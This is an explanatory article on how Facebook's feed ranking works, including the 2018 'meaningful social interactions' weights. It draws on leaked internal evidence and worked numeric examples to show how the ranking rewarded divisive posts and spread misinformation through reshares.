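# Facebook's engagement-based ranking and the internal evidence of harm behind its rising metrics

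## How Facebook ranks its feed and judges a change to it

Facebook is a social network with more than two billion users. Its owner, Meta, is run by Mark Zuckerberg and was itself called Facebook until October 2021. The network's central feature is the News Feed (now just "Feed"), a scrolling list of posts from a user's friends, groups and "pages", the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians. An algorithm orders the posts. In January 2018 the company rebuilt that algorithm around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted count of comments, reshares and other exchanges between people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who was leaving the company, copied internal documents in which employees reported that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Other documents she copied concerned the wellbeing of teenagers, mostly on Instagram, a separate Meta product with its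 own ranking. Over the same years the company's main figures for use and revenue held up or grew. People have argued since then about how much harm the ranking did and why warnings from the company's own staff changed so little.

### From a thousand posts to a sorted list

The feed dates from 2006 and originally showed posts in chronological order. Mosseri (2016), who managed the product at the time, explained in *Building a Better News Feed for You* that Facebook gave up that order because more than a billion people had joined in the first decade and no user could read everything that friends and pages posted. He added that when the ranking is wrong, people do not engage and leave dissatisfied. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) divides the process into an inventory of posts, signals about them, predictions and a relevancy score.

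*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), by three of the company's managers, describes the steps in more detail. When a user opens the app, the system gathers every post that a friend, group or page has shared with that user since the last visit, older posts the user never reached, and posts the user has seen that have since started a conversation among friends. These candidates number more than a thousand per user. The system checks them for harmful or false content, and a small model that needs little computing power cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks score those 500, and the system sorts them by score. A final pass breaks up runs of the same kind of post, so that the user does not get one video after another. All this takes about a second. According to Meta's public guide to ranking, the system then adds recommended posts from strangers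 and, last, advertisements.

The disputes are about the scoring step. Models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to do various things with a post. Meta reports having more than 100 such models, which predict likes, comments, shares, clicks and viewing time, as well as whether the user will hide the post or would call it worth their time in a survey. Their predictions often favour different posts. In an example from Lada and colleagues, a man named Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The system needs a single number for each post to rank one above the other.

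Many recommender systems (software that picks items for users) get that number from a linear weighting of different user behaviours, as Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, observe. In general form:

$$S(u,p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, P_k(u,p)$$

*S(u,p)* is the score of post *p* for user *u*, and *k* runs through the *K* kinds of action that the models predict. *P_k(u,p)* is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k* on the post or, for something like viewing time, the predicted amount. The weight *w_k* is the number of points that one action of kind *k* adds, so *S* is the expected number of points the post will get from this user. Facebook (2021) uses *Y* for the predictions and *V* for the final score.

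An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the ranking. Suppose Juan will like the video with probability 0.30 and comment on it with probability 0.02, while for the article the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.06. A like is worth one point. If a comment is worth three, the video scores 0.36 and the article 0.28, so the video ranks first. If a comment is worth ten, the video scores 0.50 and the article 0.70, so the article ranks first. The two tie when a comment is worth five. The company can therefore reverse the order by changing what a comment is worth, even though Juan and the posts stay the same.

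Recorded actions like these are called engagement, and engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement the models predict. The company says its goal is what Lada and colleagues call long-term value for the user. That value is hard to measure, so the company uses engagement, which a computer can count, as a proxy. The company also surveys users about which interactions they found meaningful and uses the answers to adjust how much each prediction counts, but surveys reach few people, while the system records every click.

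Weights also affect what people write. Part of Milli and colleagues' analysis considers content producers who respond strategically to the weights. If comments earn more, a publisher has a reason to write posts that draw comments. The actual numbers are therefore of public interest, but Meta has disclosed little about them. After a Senate hearing in April 2021, Senator Chris Coons told the company that researchers need to know how it weights its signals as well as which signals it uses. Meta (2023) replied 22 months later by pointing to its quarterly reports on the most-viewed posts. The 2018 weights became public through the leak. They are now historical, since the models and their inputs "change frequently", according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026.

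### Testing a change

Facebook says it tests any ranking change before launch, according to Metz's CNN Business report on internal notes, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The usual tool is the A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the changed feed or the old one and analysts compare the two groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. With millions of users in each group, analysts can detect even a shift of a fraction of a percent.

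Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked note by a team that worked on societal violence, describes one such test. The team wanted to reduce inflammatory posts in countries it classed as at risk. It planned to try limiting how fast posts could move down a chain of reshares (a reshare is a user passing on someone else's post), demoting posts two or more reshares from their origin, and removing the points a post gained because the models predicted that people further down the chain would share it. For a month, three percent of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States would get one of these changes, and another one percent would serve as the control group. The team would then compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

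A month may be too short to show how users will respond to a change. They may click on something because it is new and later tire of it, or put up with a worse feed for a while before they gradually leave. To measure slow effects, a company can keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old version long after everyone else has moved to the new one. Facebook kept one for its 2018 ranking change and surveyed the people in it. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the write-up among the leaked documents.

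Both methods can miss how publishers respond to a ranking change. A publisher looks at how its whole audience responds to its posts. While only one percent of users have a new ranking that favours comments, provocative posts do hardly better than before, and the publisher has little reason to change what it posts. Once everyone has the new ranking, the publisher has reason to be more provocative. People in a holdout follow the same publishers, so they receive the more provocative posts too, and comparing them with other users misses much of the effect. A ranking change could therefore do well in every test and still make the supply of posts worse.

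In product testing, a goal metric is the figure a team must raise, and a guardrail metric is one that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. The simplest rule is to launch any change that raises the goal without breaking a guardrail, so the choice of goal and guardrails strongly affects what gets launched. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents, describes MSI as the feed's own measure of success after 2018. It also quotes an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team that had proposed a ranking change to limit false and divisive posts. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was therefore a goal for the feed team but worked as a guardrail for Stepanov's team.

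### Sessions, active people and revenue

Two other figures appear often in the documents. Sessions are separate visits to the app, and daily active people is the number of different people who use the service on a given day. Someone who opens Facebook six times in a day adds six sessions and one daily active person. If she cuts back to two visits, sessions fall by four but daily active people stays the same. Neither figure measures how long she stays or whether she is glad she visited.

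The technology critic Tristan Harris testified at the 2021 hearing that Facebook now judged its teams on figures such as the number of sessions and growth in seven-day active users, rather than on time spent. Coons asked Meta whether this was right and requested a list of the metrics. The company neither confirmed nor denied Harris's account and gave no list. It replied that its evaluation of staff "does not turn on any single goal or metric", that safety, security, engagement and the amount of objectionable content all counted, and that it would not consider a team successful if that team raised both engagement and problematic content. Meta stated this as its policy but did not explain what happens when the figures conflict, which Coons had also asked.

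Facebook has a commercial reason to watch these numbers. It is free to use, and the company sells its users' attention to advertisers, who supplied nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020, by Hagey and Horwitz's account. People spend most of their time on Facebook in the feed. Haugen told investigators in the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021) that longer sessions put more posts and more advertisements on the screen. Meta has warned investors for years that a fall in users' engagement could significantly harm its revenue. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, contrasts that warning with Zuckerberg's denial to Congress that the company aims to increase time spent. The two positions can both hold, because a company can accept shorter visits if it believes that people will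 keep coming back, and Zuckerberg predicted in 2018 that his change would reduce time spent.

Ranking itself does well by those figures. In a May 2018 slide deck titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee called the evidence in its favour "extensive, and nearly universal", and wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on leaked documents about one such trial, which the company abandoned. But the employee also raised a concern that usage figures could not settle. Because ranking hides posts from people a user doesn't care about, the user can add "friends" freely, and friendship on Facebook comes to mean less. The employee argued that when people have many loose ties, they share fewer personal things and bad content spreads further.

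### The integrity team

Facebook's integrity staff were responsible for reducing harmful and false content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company has an integrity team to find those cases and limit the damage. Haugen worked in Civic Integrity, the part of that team that dealt with elections and political content and met for two hours every week to review launches and projects. The company dissolved the unit in December 2020 and moved most of its people into a larger integrity organisation. Meta wrote in 2023 that it places integrity teams inside its product groups and that "many changes" go through an Integrity Review before launch.

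These teams could act in two ways. They could train classifiers, models that recognise a type of content such as hate speech, and then remove or demote whatever the classifiers caught. Or they could propose changes to the ranking that applied to every post. The *Big Levers* note favoured these "content-agnostic" changes, because the classifiers had poor coverage in many at-risk countries and because a change to how posts spread seemed easier to defend than judgements about single posts. The difficulty is that changing everyone's ranking also changes everyone's engagement figures.

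Meta judges this work mainly by prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts breaking the company's rules. For the third quarter of 2022, it put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.02 percent, or two views in every 10,000. A post that insults half the people in a country without breaking a rule does not raise the figure, so the posts in a feed can become angrier while prevalence stays flat.

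### Where the evidence comes from

The company's public posts are good evidence of the steps in ranking but weak evidence of whether ranking does harm. Most of what outsiders know about that harm started with Haugen. The Wall Street Journal published the first articles based on her documents in September 2021. She also disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of listed companies, and Congress received redacted copies, according to an NPR report in WHYY's *The Facebook Papers*. Eight whistleblower reports accompanied the documents to the regulator, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. A consortium of news outlets obtained the redacted set and began publishing in October 2021. Readers of this coverage saw sentences that reporters had selected and seldom saw a whole memo.

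The technology site Gizmodo set out to publish the documents themselves, advised on redactions by a committee of outside academics and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. It says the full collection has more than 1,300 documents. The batches in its log, from April 2022 to June 2023, total about 180, or roughly one in seven. The committee withheld material to protect junior employees and users, and to avoid exposing how Meta fights trafficking and disinformation. Gizmodo left out two documents that matter here, parts one and three of an internal series explaining the MSI metric.

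The collection was incomplete even before anyone redacted it. Haugen took only documents that she could open and thought important, and Zuckerberg told investors in October 2021 that selective leaks gave a false picture of the company. This objection is stronger against some uses of the documents than others. If a memo records that a test cut misinformation by some amount, the documents Haugen left behind do not change that result, though they might include a later test that failed to repeat it. But her selection cannot show how common internal warnings were, or how often managers acted on them.

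A memo also gives its author's view, which colleagues did not always share. Employees disagreed with "Is Ranking Good?" in the comments. Under the *Big Levers* note, a colleague pointed out that a chart linking long reshare chains to misinformation used only American data, and asked whether the pattern held in the countries where the team meant to run the test. Haugen's commentary also needs to be read with care. She knew some of the work firsthand, but she told the House investigators that she had not read one of the papers closely, and she guessed at the answers to several of their questions.

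Lawsuits against Meta later brought out more documents through discovery, the stage of a case in which each side must hand over relevant material. Discovery can uncover files that no leaker copied, and lawyers can question a memo's author under oath. But the public mostly sees the plaintiffs' filings, in which lawyers quote the sentences that help their case.

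## Meaningful social interactions: what the 2018 score counted

### Two reasons for the change

In public, Facebook said it made the 2018 change for users' wellbeing. A month earlier, David Ginsberg, who directed research at Facebook, and Moira Burke, a social psychologist there, had set out the supporting research in *Hard Questions* (2017). They separated passive use (reading and watching) from active use, such as messaging friends or commenting on their posts. In one experiment they describe, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who sent or received more messages, comments and profile posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger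 when they talked with close friends.

These findings cover fewer kinds of interaction than the score that followed. The benefit came from one-to-one exchanges, and Ginsberg and Burke wrote that broadcasting status updates was not enough. They also cite a study from UC San Diego and Yale in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though Facebook counts likes as interaction. None of the studies they describe examined arguments between strangers under news stories.

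Zuckerberg announced the change on 11 January 2018 in a post that Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported the same day. He was changing the product teams' goal from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He wrote that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience". He expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall at first, but thought the business would benefit in the long run.

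Time spent on Facebook was already falling. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reports that Zuckerberg said at the end of January that earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, had cut it by about 5 percent in the last quarter of 2017, or roughly 50 million hours a day. He also argued that time spent interacting with people earns Facebook more than passive time, because people will look at advertisements to get to something they care about but skip past them after a viral video. He was open about the company's commercial interest in interaction but said less about the trend that worried his staff.

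Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people share their own news and photos, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist recalled in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to think the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the reason.

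The two aims, protecting users' wellbeing and stopping the decline in comments, were largely compatible. In an internal training video, an employee told colleagues that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook needed to know whether people felt better to judge the first aim, and only whether they commented more to judge the second. The score counted comments and similar actions, so it measured the second aim directly. It measured wellbeing only if the comments people wrote were of the kind that the research had found to be good for them.

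Facebook has since stressed the first reason. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff before Haugen's television interview in October 2021, the company said that research on wellbeing had "heavily" driven the change, and linked to Ginsberg and Burke's post. It conceded that most people have a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, whose posts also appear more often when a feed shows more from friends and family.

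Mosseri (2018) announced the changes to publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The feed would show fewer public posts and favour posts that Facebook predicted a user would want to discuss with friends. Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most reach, while pages that prompted conversations between friends would lose less. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mosseri gave no weights, but publishers could tell from the announcement that comments had become more valuable.

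### A little over a month to set the weights

The News Feed team adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. Metz describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which employees explained how they had developed the formula. They had asked how to use "rigorous research and science" to decide, "in a little over one month", how much a like or a comment should count. They used a survey, experiments and other user data, along with a good deal of trial and error and human judgement.

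The survey went to more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries and asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the form of the interaction. Employees wrote that the answers "helped validate" and "fine tune" what they had found in the company's data. The survey was therefore a check on the weights, which were based in large part on other evidence. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or about what others wrote in the comments.

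In the experiments, Facebook gave some posts "a little more likes" and others "a little more comments". Analysts used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write, given the feedback on their earlier ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten extra comments led people to write as many new posts as a hundred extra likes did. A comment would then deserve ten times the weight of a like, whether the comments were kind or just provoked a reply. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which was the problem Facebook faced internally, and showed much less about what people find meaningful. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Facebook had found a virtuous circle in which responses from friends led users to post even more.

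Since 2016 users had been able to respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. Facebook made each of these emoji reactions worth five likes. Merrill and Oremus explain the reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post has presumably made a stronger impression. In 2017 the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted just "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook habitually gave very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt, with live video weighted at up to 600.

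Before the launch, an employee playing "devil's advocate" asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones (Nieman Lab, 2021). In the employee's example, described in a news report carried by Canal Meio, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while a post claiming that the political strategist Steve Bannon had punched Hillary Clinton would get angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company knew of the problem and was working hard not to promote engagement bait. Posts that beg for comments are fairly easy to define and demote, but the employee was worried about divisive posts, which draw reactions without asking for them.

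### The points

The resulting metric adds up the interactions on a post. Each interaction earns a weight for its type, which the company could multiply by a figure for how close the two people are:

$$\text{MSI}(p)=\sum_{i} w_i\, m_i$$

Here *i* runs through the interactions on post *p*, *w_i* is the weight for that type of interaction, and *m_i* is the multiplier for the relationship. Metz gives the weights for the first half of 2018 and two of the multipliers (0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers). The table uses these values.

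| Interaction | Multiplier 1 | Same group (0.5) | Strangers (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video.

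Hagey and Horwitz put a reply to an event invitation at five points and a "significant" RSVP at 30, while Metz gives a single figure of 15. The reporters may have worked from different documents or different versions of the metric. The two accounts agree on likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which have the most influence on ranking in the feed.

The table fits poorly with the survey, in which respondents said that the person mattered more than the type of interaction. The weights for types run from 1 to 30, while the relationship multipliers in the table differ by a factor of little more than three. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earns nine points, while a "love" reaction at full value earns five. Close friends may have had a multiplier above 1, but it would have to be very large for the relationship to count as much as the type.

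An invented example shows how the points add up. A woman posts a family photo that draws 60 likes, 8 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments. Assume a multiplier of 1 throughout:

$$60\times 1+8\times 5+2\times 30=160$$

Meanwhile, someone in a town's Facebook group starts a quarrel about closing a school. The post draws 10 likes, 30 angry reactions, 20 significant comments and 5 significant reshares:

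$$10\times 1+30\times 5+20\times 30+5\times 30=910$$

If all of these come from fellow members of the group, the 0.5 multiplier cuts the total to 455, still nearly three times the photo's score, even though the photo drew more responses (70 against 65). The angry reactions account for only a small part of the gap. Facebook set their weight to zero in September 2020, and at that weight the quarrel scores 760 before the multiplier and 380 after it, almost all from comments and reshares.

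The formula favours any post that makes people write at length or share it, whether or not they are quarrelling. A photo of a new baby with 40 significant comments of congratulation would earn 1,200 points from those comments alone, easily outscoring the quarrel. Facebook adopted the weights before anyone had measured at full scale whether they mostly promoted posts like the baby photo or quarrels.

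### Points from further down the chain

According to Hagey and Horwitz, the ranking also boosted posts that the algorithm predicted people would share or comment on as the posts moved down a chain of reshares. Staff called this part of the score downstream MSI.

Suppose Ana posts a rumour about a local clinic, and Facebook is ranking it for her friend Ben's feed. Ben might reshare the post, his friend Cleo might reshare it again, and Cleo's friend Dev might then comment on it. Neither Cleo nor Dev knows Ana. Without downstream MSI, the post's place in Ben's feed depends on what Ben will probably do with it. Downstream MSI adds what Cleo, Dev and others like them would probably do if he reshared it.

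As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ben's own likely responses to the rumour are worth 0.4 points. The models also predict a 2 percent chance that he will reshare it, and 60 points' worth of further comments and reshares if he does. A simple version of the calculation adds 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 points, which raises the score from 0.4 to 1.6. Ben may then find the rumour near the top of his feed, although he has little interest in it, because people he has never met are likely to respond if he reshares it.

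Downstream MSI predicts how far a post will spread, so it can lift Ana's post in Ben's feed before anyone has reshared it. Reshare depth, which Facebook's *Big Levers* note treats as a separate lever, measures how far a post has already travelled, and a demotion for depth would lower Cleo's reshare in Dev's feed. Facebook had promised that the change would build the feed around friends and family, but downstream MSI gave extra points to posts likely to travel beyond them. In the spring of 2020, the company removed it for posts about civic matters and health.

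### From counts to predictions

The totals of 160 and 455 are final counts, which the company can only know afterwards. The live feed works with predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reconstructs the calculation from Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents. He offers it as his "best understanding". It is the general scoring formula from the previous section with one more factor, *a(u,p)*, for the user's affinity with the poster:

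$$S(u,p)=a(u,p)\sum_{k} w_k\,P_k(u,p)$$

Since the predictions differ from user to user, the two posts from the example can come out in a different order for different people.

Maya is a cousin of the woman with the photo and also belongs to the town group. In this example, with invented probabilities, the models give her a 30 percent chance of liking the photo, 4 percent of reacting with "love" and 1 percent of writing a significant comment, which makes 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30, or 0.80 points. For the quarrel, they give her a 2 percent chance of a like, 6 percent of an angry reaction, 4 percent of a significant comment and 1 percent of a significant reshare, which makes 1.82 points, or 0.91 after halving. Maya therefore sees the quarrel first. She is more than seven times as likely to like the photo as to write a significant comment on the quarrel, but the 4 percent chance of that comment accounts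 for two-thirds of the quarrel's score.

Maya's brother Tom likes family photos as much as she does but seldom argues online. The models predict a 2 percent chance that he will like the quarrel, a 2 percent chance that he will leave an angry reaction and a 1 percent chance that he will comment. The quarrel scores 0.21 after halving, well below the photo. Because the models learn from past behaviour, Maya's earlier arguments make it more likely that she will be shown new ones.

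Narayanan argues that the affinity adjustment, which engineers set by hand, deliberately works against engagement prediction. If it only reflected people's preference for posts from friends, it would be unnecessary, because a model that predicts engagement should learn that preference from each user's clicks. In his account, Facebook wanted friends and family in the feed even where other posts would draw more responses today, hoping for a long-term satisfaction that the algorithm cannot measure. On this reading, the designers knew that predicted interaction was an imperfect measure of what they wanted, and they corrected for who was interacting but not for what people said to each other.

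### What the points left out

The score's most obvious omission was tone. "You are a disgrace to this country" earned 30 points because it has more than five different words, while the one-word comment "Congratulations!" earned fewer. Merrill and Oremus report that even a single character, such as a full stop, counted for as much as 15 likes until Facebook changed the rule in 2020, and that people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Every emoji reaction, including the angry face and the heart, was worth five likes. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click the angry face to signal dislike, although that click could lead the ranking to show more posts of the same kind.

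Some of this could be fixed within the metric, and staff worked on it. The leaked documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a later plan to stop engagement bait, bullying and spammy commenting from adding to MSI, which implies that at least some of these had been counted as meaningful.

Reading also added nothing to MSI. A user who learns from a neighbour's post that the water will be off tomorrow, but doesn't interact with it, adds no points. Facebook partly intended this, since it had concluded that passive use did people little good. But the research it cited concerned mood and loneliness, and people also use the site to find things out. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, told Metz that people in Myanmar see Facebook as more of a news service than a personal network. MSI was a poor measure of what those users came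 for. It was only one part of the feed's ranking, and Ginsberg and Burke wrote in December 2017 that the ranking also promoted posts that people would find personally informative. But a team that had to raise MSI got no credit for those posts.

Reshares are a stranger case, because the survey had found that many respondents put little value on having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The metric nevertheless made a plain reshare worth five likes and a significant one worth 30, as much as a significant comment. The sharer and those friends may value their exchange even if the original author does not, which would justify points for the conversation that follows a reshare. But a plain reshare earned its five points even when no conversation followed.

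### How new the score was

Facebook disputes that the change was as dramatic as critics suggest. A spokeswoman told Metz that it was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said a "significant amount" of research had gone into MSI, and that before launch the company ran three tests on a subset of users, varying the strength of the score.

She was right that the inputs were not new. Mosseri said in his announcement that Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts. Hand-set weights were older still. Narayanan describes EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used around 2010, which combined the user's affinity with the poster, a manual weight for the type of item (photos counted for more than text, for example) and the item's age. But Zuckerberg called the 2018 update a "major change", and the company now judged its feed by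 the same weighted count that it used to rank posts. Mosseri told CNN at the time that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing interactions, but the new goal for the product teams suggests that the correction was more than slight.

The testing is harder to assess, because the spokeswoman did not say what the three tests measured. Zuckerman thought a change that rewired the whole network called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". Tests on a subset of users also could not show how publishers and political parties would rewrite their posts once the new ranking reached everyone.

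## How the ranking rewarded outrage, according to Facebook's own staff

By the end of 2018, Facebook employees were writing to each other that the new ranking rewarded outrage. That charge covers three processes, each of which can happen without the others. In selection, the ranking puts the quarrel over the town's school above the family photo in Maya's feed because she is likely to comment on it. Resharing spreads the quarrel to people who don't know the post's author or the town. Production changes when the local newspaper sees how many comments the quarrel drew and writes its next headline to start another.

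People call all of this "amplification". Strictly, a ranking amplifies a post if it gives that post more exposure than a stated alternative would, such as showing the newest posts first. Most of the staff's findings compare one kind of post with another under the same ranking, so they are good evidence of what the score tended to reward but weaker evidence of how much extra exposure it gave. A/B tests and holdouts miss much of any change in what people post, so staff relied mostly on what publishers and politicians told them about those changes.

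### Posts that start arguments

In November 2018 a Facebook employee wrote a research memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The employee analysed posts linking to the online publisher BuzzFeed and, as Metz reports, found that those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The employee then looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

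This correlation does not establish that hostile comments cause clicks, since a post's subject, such as race or abortion, may draw both. But a later experiment makes a causal link more plausible. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers Donati and Song randomly assigned about a million viewers of a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts to different comment sections and found that negative or opposing comments led to more clicks, comments and reactions.

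Hostile comments earned a post the same points as kind ones, so an angry comment section raised its score, and the extra clicks brought its publisher visitors. The memo's author thought some publishers would resist the temptation and others would maximise profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing. He or she compared the resulting posts to fast food, whose long-term harm outweighs its short-term value, and wrote that the financial incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

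Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook data scientists studied emoji reactions in 2019 and found the angry face "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation, civic toxicity, health misinformation and anti-vaccine content. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Merrill and Oremus give no ratio or sample size, so the size of these differences is unclear.

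Even a fairly large ratio would leave most angry reactions on ordinary posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of posts are misinformation and that each of these draws three times as many angry reactions as any other post. The share of angry reactions that goes to misinformation is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 3}{0.02\times 3+0.98\times 1}\approx 0.06$$

or about 6 percent. The other 94 percent go to posts that are not misinformation, some of which may report a crime or a corrupt official. Facebook's employees argued over this. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. An angry reaction is therefore a poor way to identify a bad post. A score that gives points for it will still favour misinformation over otherwise similar posts, on average.

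Angry reactions were also rare. A 2020 document put them at 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the original five points each, before any multiplier, anger would have added about 2 billion points a week and love 55 billion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the headline and graphic on Merrill and Oremus's article for implying that Facebook had singled out anger, when the other new reactions carried the same weight. That correction is fair about what the engineers intended, but equal weights can still have unequal effects when one reaction is common on false health claims and another on wedding photos.

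After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence. This is better evidence than the 2019 comparison that the ranking had selected for such content, because the company changed the ranking itself. But Facebook also changed other weights and the rules for comments in the same revision, so the change to the angry reaction may account for only part of the improvement.

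Zuckerberg had described the general pattern publicly in a note of 15 November 2018, which Facebook (2020) later emailed to Dutch officials. He wrote that people engage more with a post, on average, as it gets close to the line of what the company prohibits, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern reappeared wherever the company drew the line, he wrote. He reported it for almost every category of content, including photos that were nearly nude and offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech, and thought it might also apply to the groups people join. On a press call the same day, the company called this a "basic incentive problem" and said that cable news and tabloids share it (transcript in Facebook, 2018).

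Zuckerberg did not give the data behind his claim, and he was describing engagement in general rather than MSI. Still, it is striking that the head of the company reported a large class of posts for which engagement is a poor measure of what people value. His comparison with tabloids is only partly reassuring, because a tabloid editor decides each day how far to go, while a feed sorted by predicted engagement will promote whatever provokes people unless engineers build in a penalty.

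Zuckerberg's solution was a penalty. The company would train its systems to recognise borderline posts and distribute them less the closer they came to the line, so that nobody would gain by approaching it. But Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. If Facebook's systems judged a post to be bad, the company could cut its score in half. That would send a post with a score of 300 far down the feed, but a post with a score of a billion would still have 500 million and stay at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", an employee wrote. The penalty could therefore fail on the posts that the ranking had promoted most.

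### Posts that travel

Integrity researchers also studied how posts spread through resharing. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", they wrote in memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. They concluded that the heavy weight given to reshared material amplified angry voices. The 2018 change also did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. By Hagey and Horwitz's account, the effect of the points given to reshares and comments outweighed that benefit.

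Some simple arithmetic shows why long chains of reshares might collect provocative posts. Suppose *N* people see a post at first, each reshares it with probability *r*, and each reshare puts it in front of *f* new people. The number of new people who see it after *n* rounds of resharing is

$$A_n=N\,(r f)^n$$

A small difference in how often people reshare posts can become a large difference in how many people see them far from their source. For example, an ordinary post and a provocative post might each start with 1,000 viewers, with each reshare reaching 50 new people. If 1 percent of viewers reshare the ordinary post, it reaches 500 new people in the first round, 250 in the second and only about 31 in the fifth. If 2 percent reshare the provocative post, it reaches 1,000 new people in every round, so its new audience in the fifth round is 32 times as large.

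This would happen to some extent without any ranking. Facebook said in its 2021 memo to staff that polarising content and misinformation also exist on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, which do not rank posts by algorithm. On Facebook, though, the ranking affects how many people each reshare reaches, which is *f* in the formula. The points for reshares and downstream MSI both raised a post in the next person's feed.

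In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He wrote that harmful content could go viral, "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". Facebook's classifiers and reviewers need time to assess a post, and most of its audience may have seen it before they act.

Hagey and Horwitz quote no figure for "inordinately prevalent", so the phrase is hard to interpret. The finding could mean that the ranking pushed bad posts down the chains, or that people simply like to pass such posts on. When Facebook tested reducing the downstream part of the score for civic and health posts, early results showed less false content spreading. Users were as free to reshare as before, so the ranking must have caused some of the spread.

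### What publishers learned

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official in the fall of 2018 to say that the most divisive content publishers made was going viral, which gave them a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti also complained of junk science, "extremely disturbing news" and gross images. He wrote that MSI ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions".

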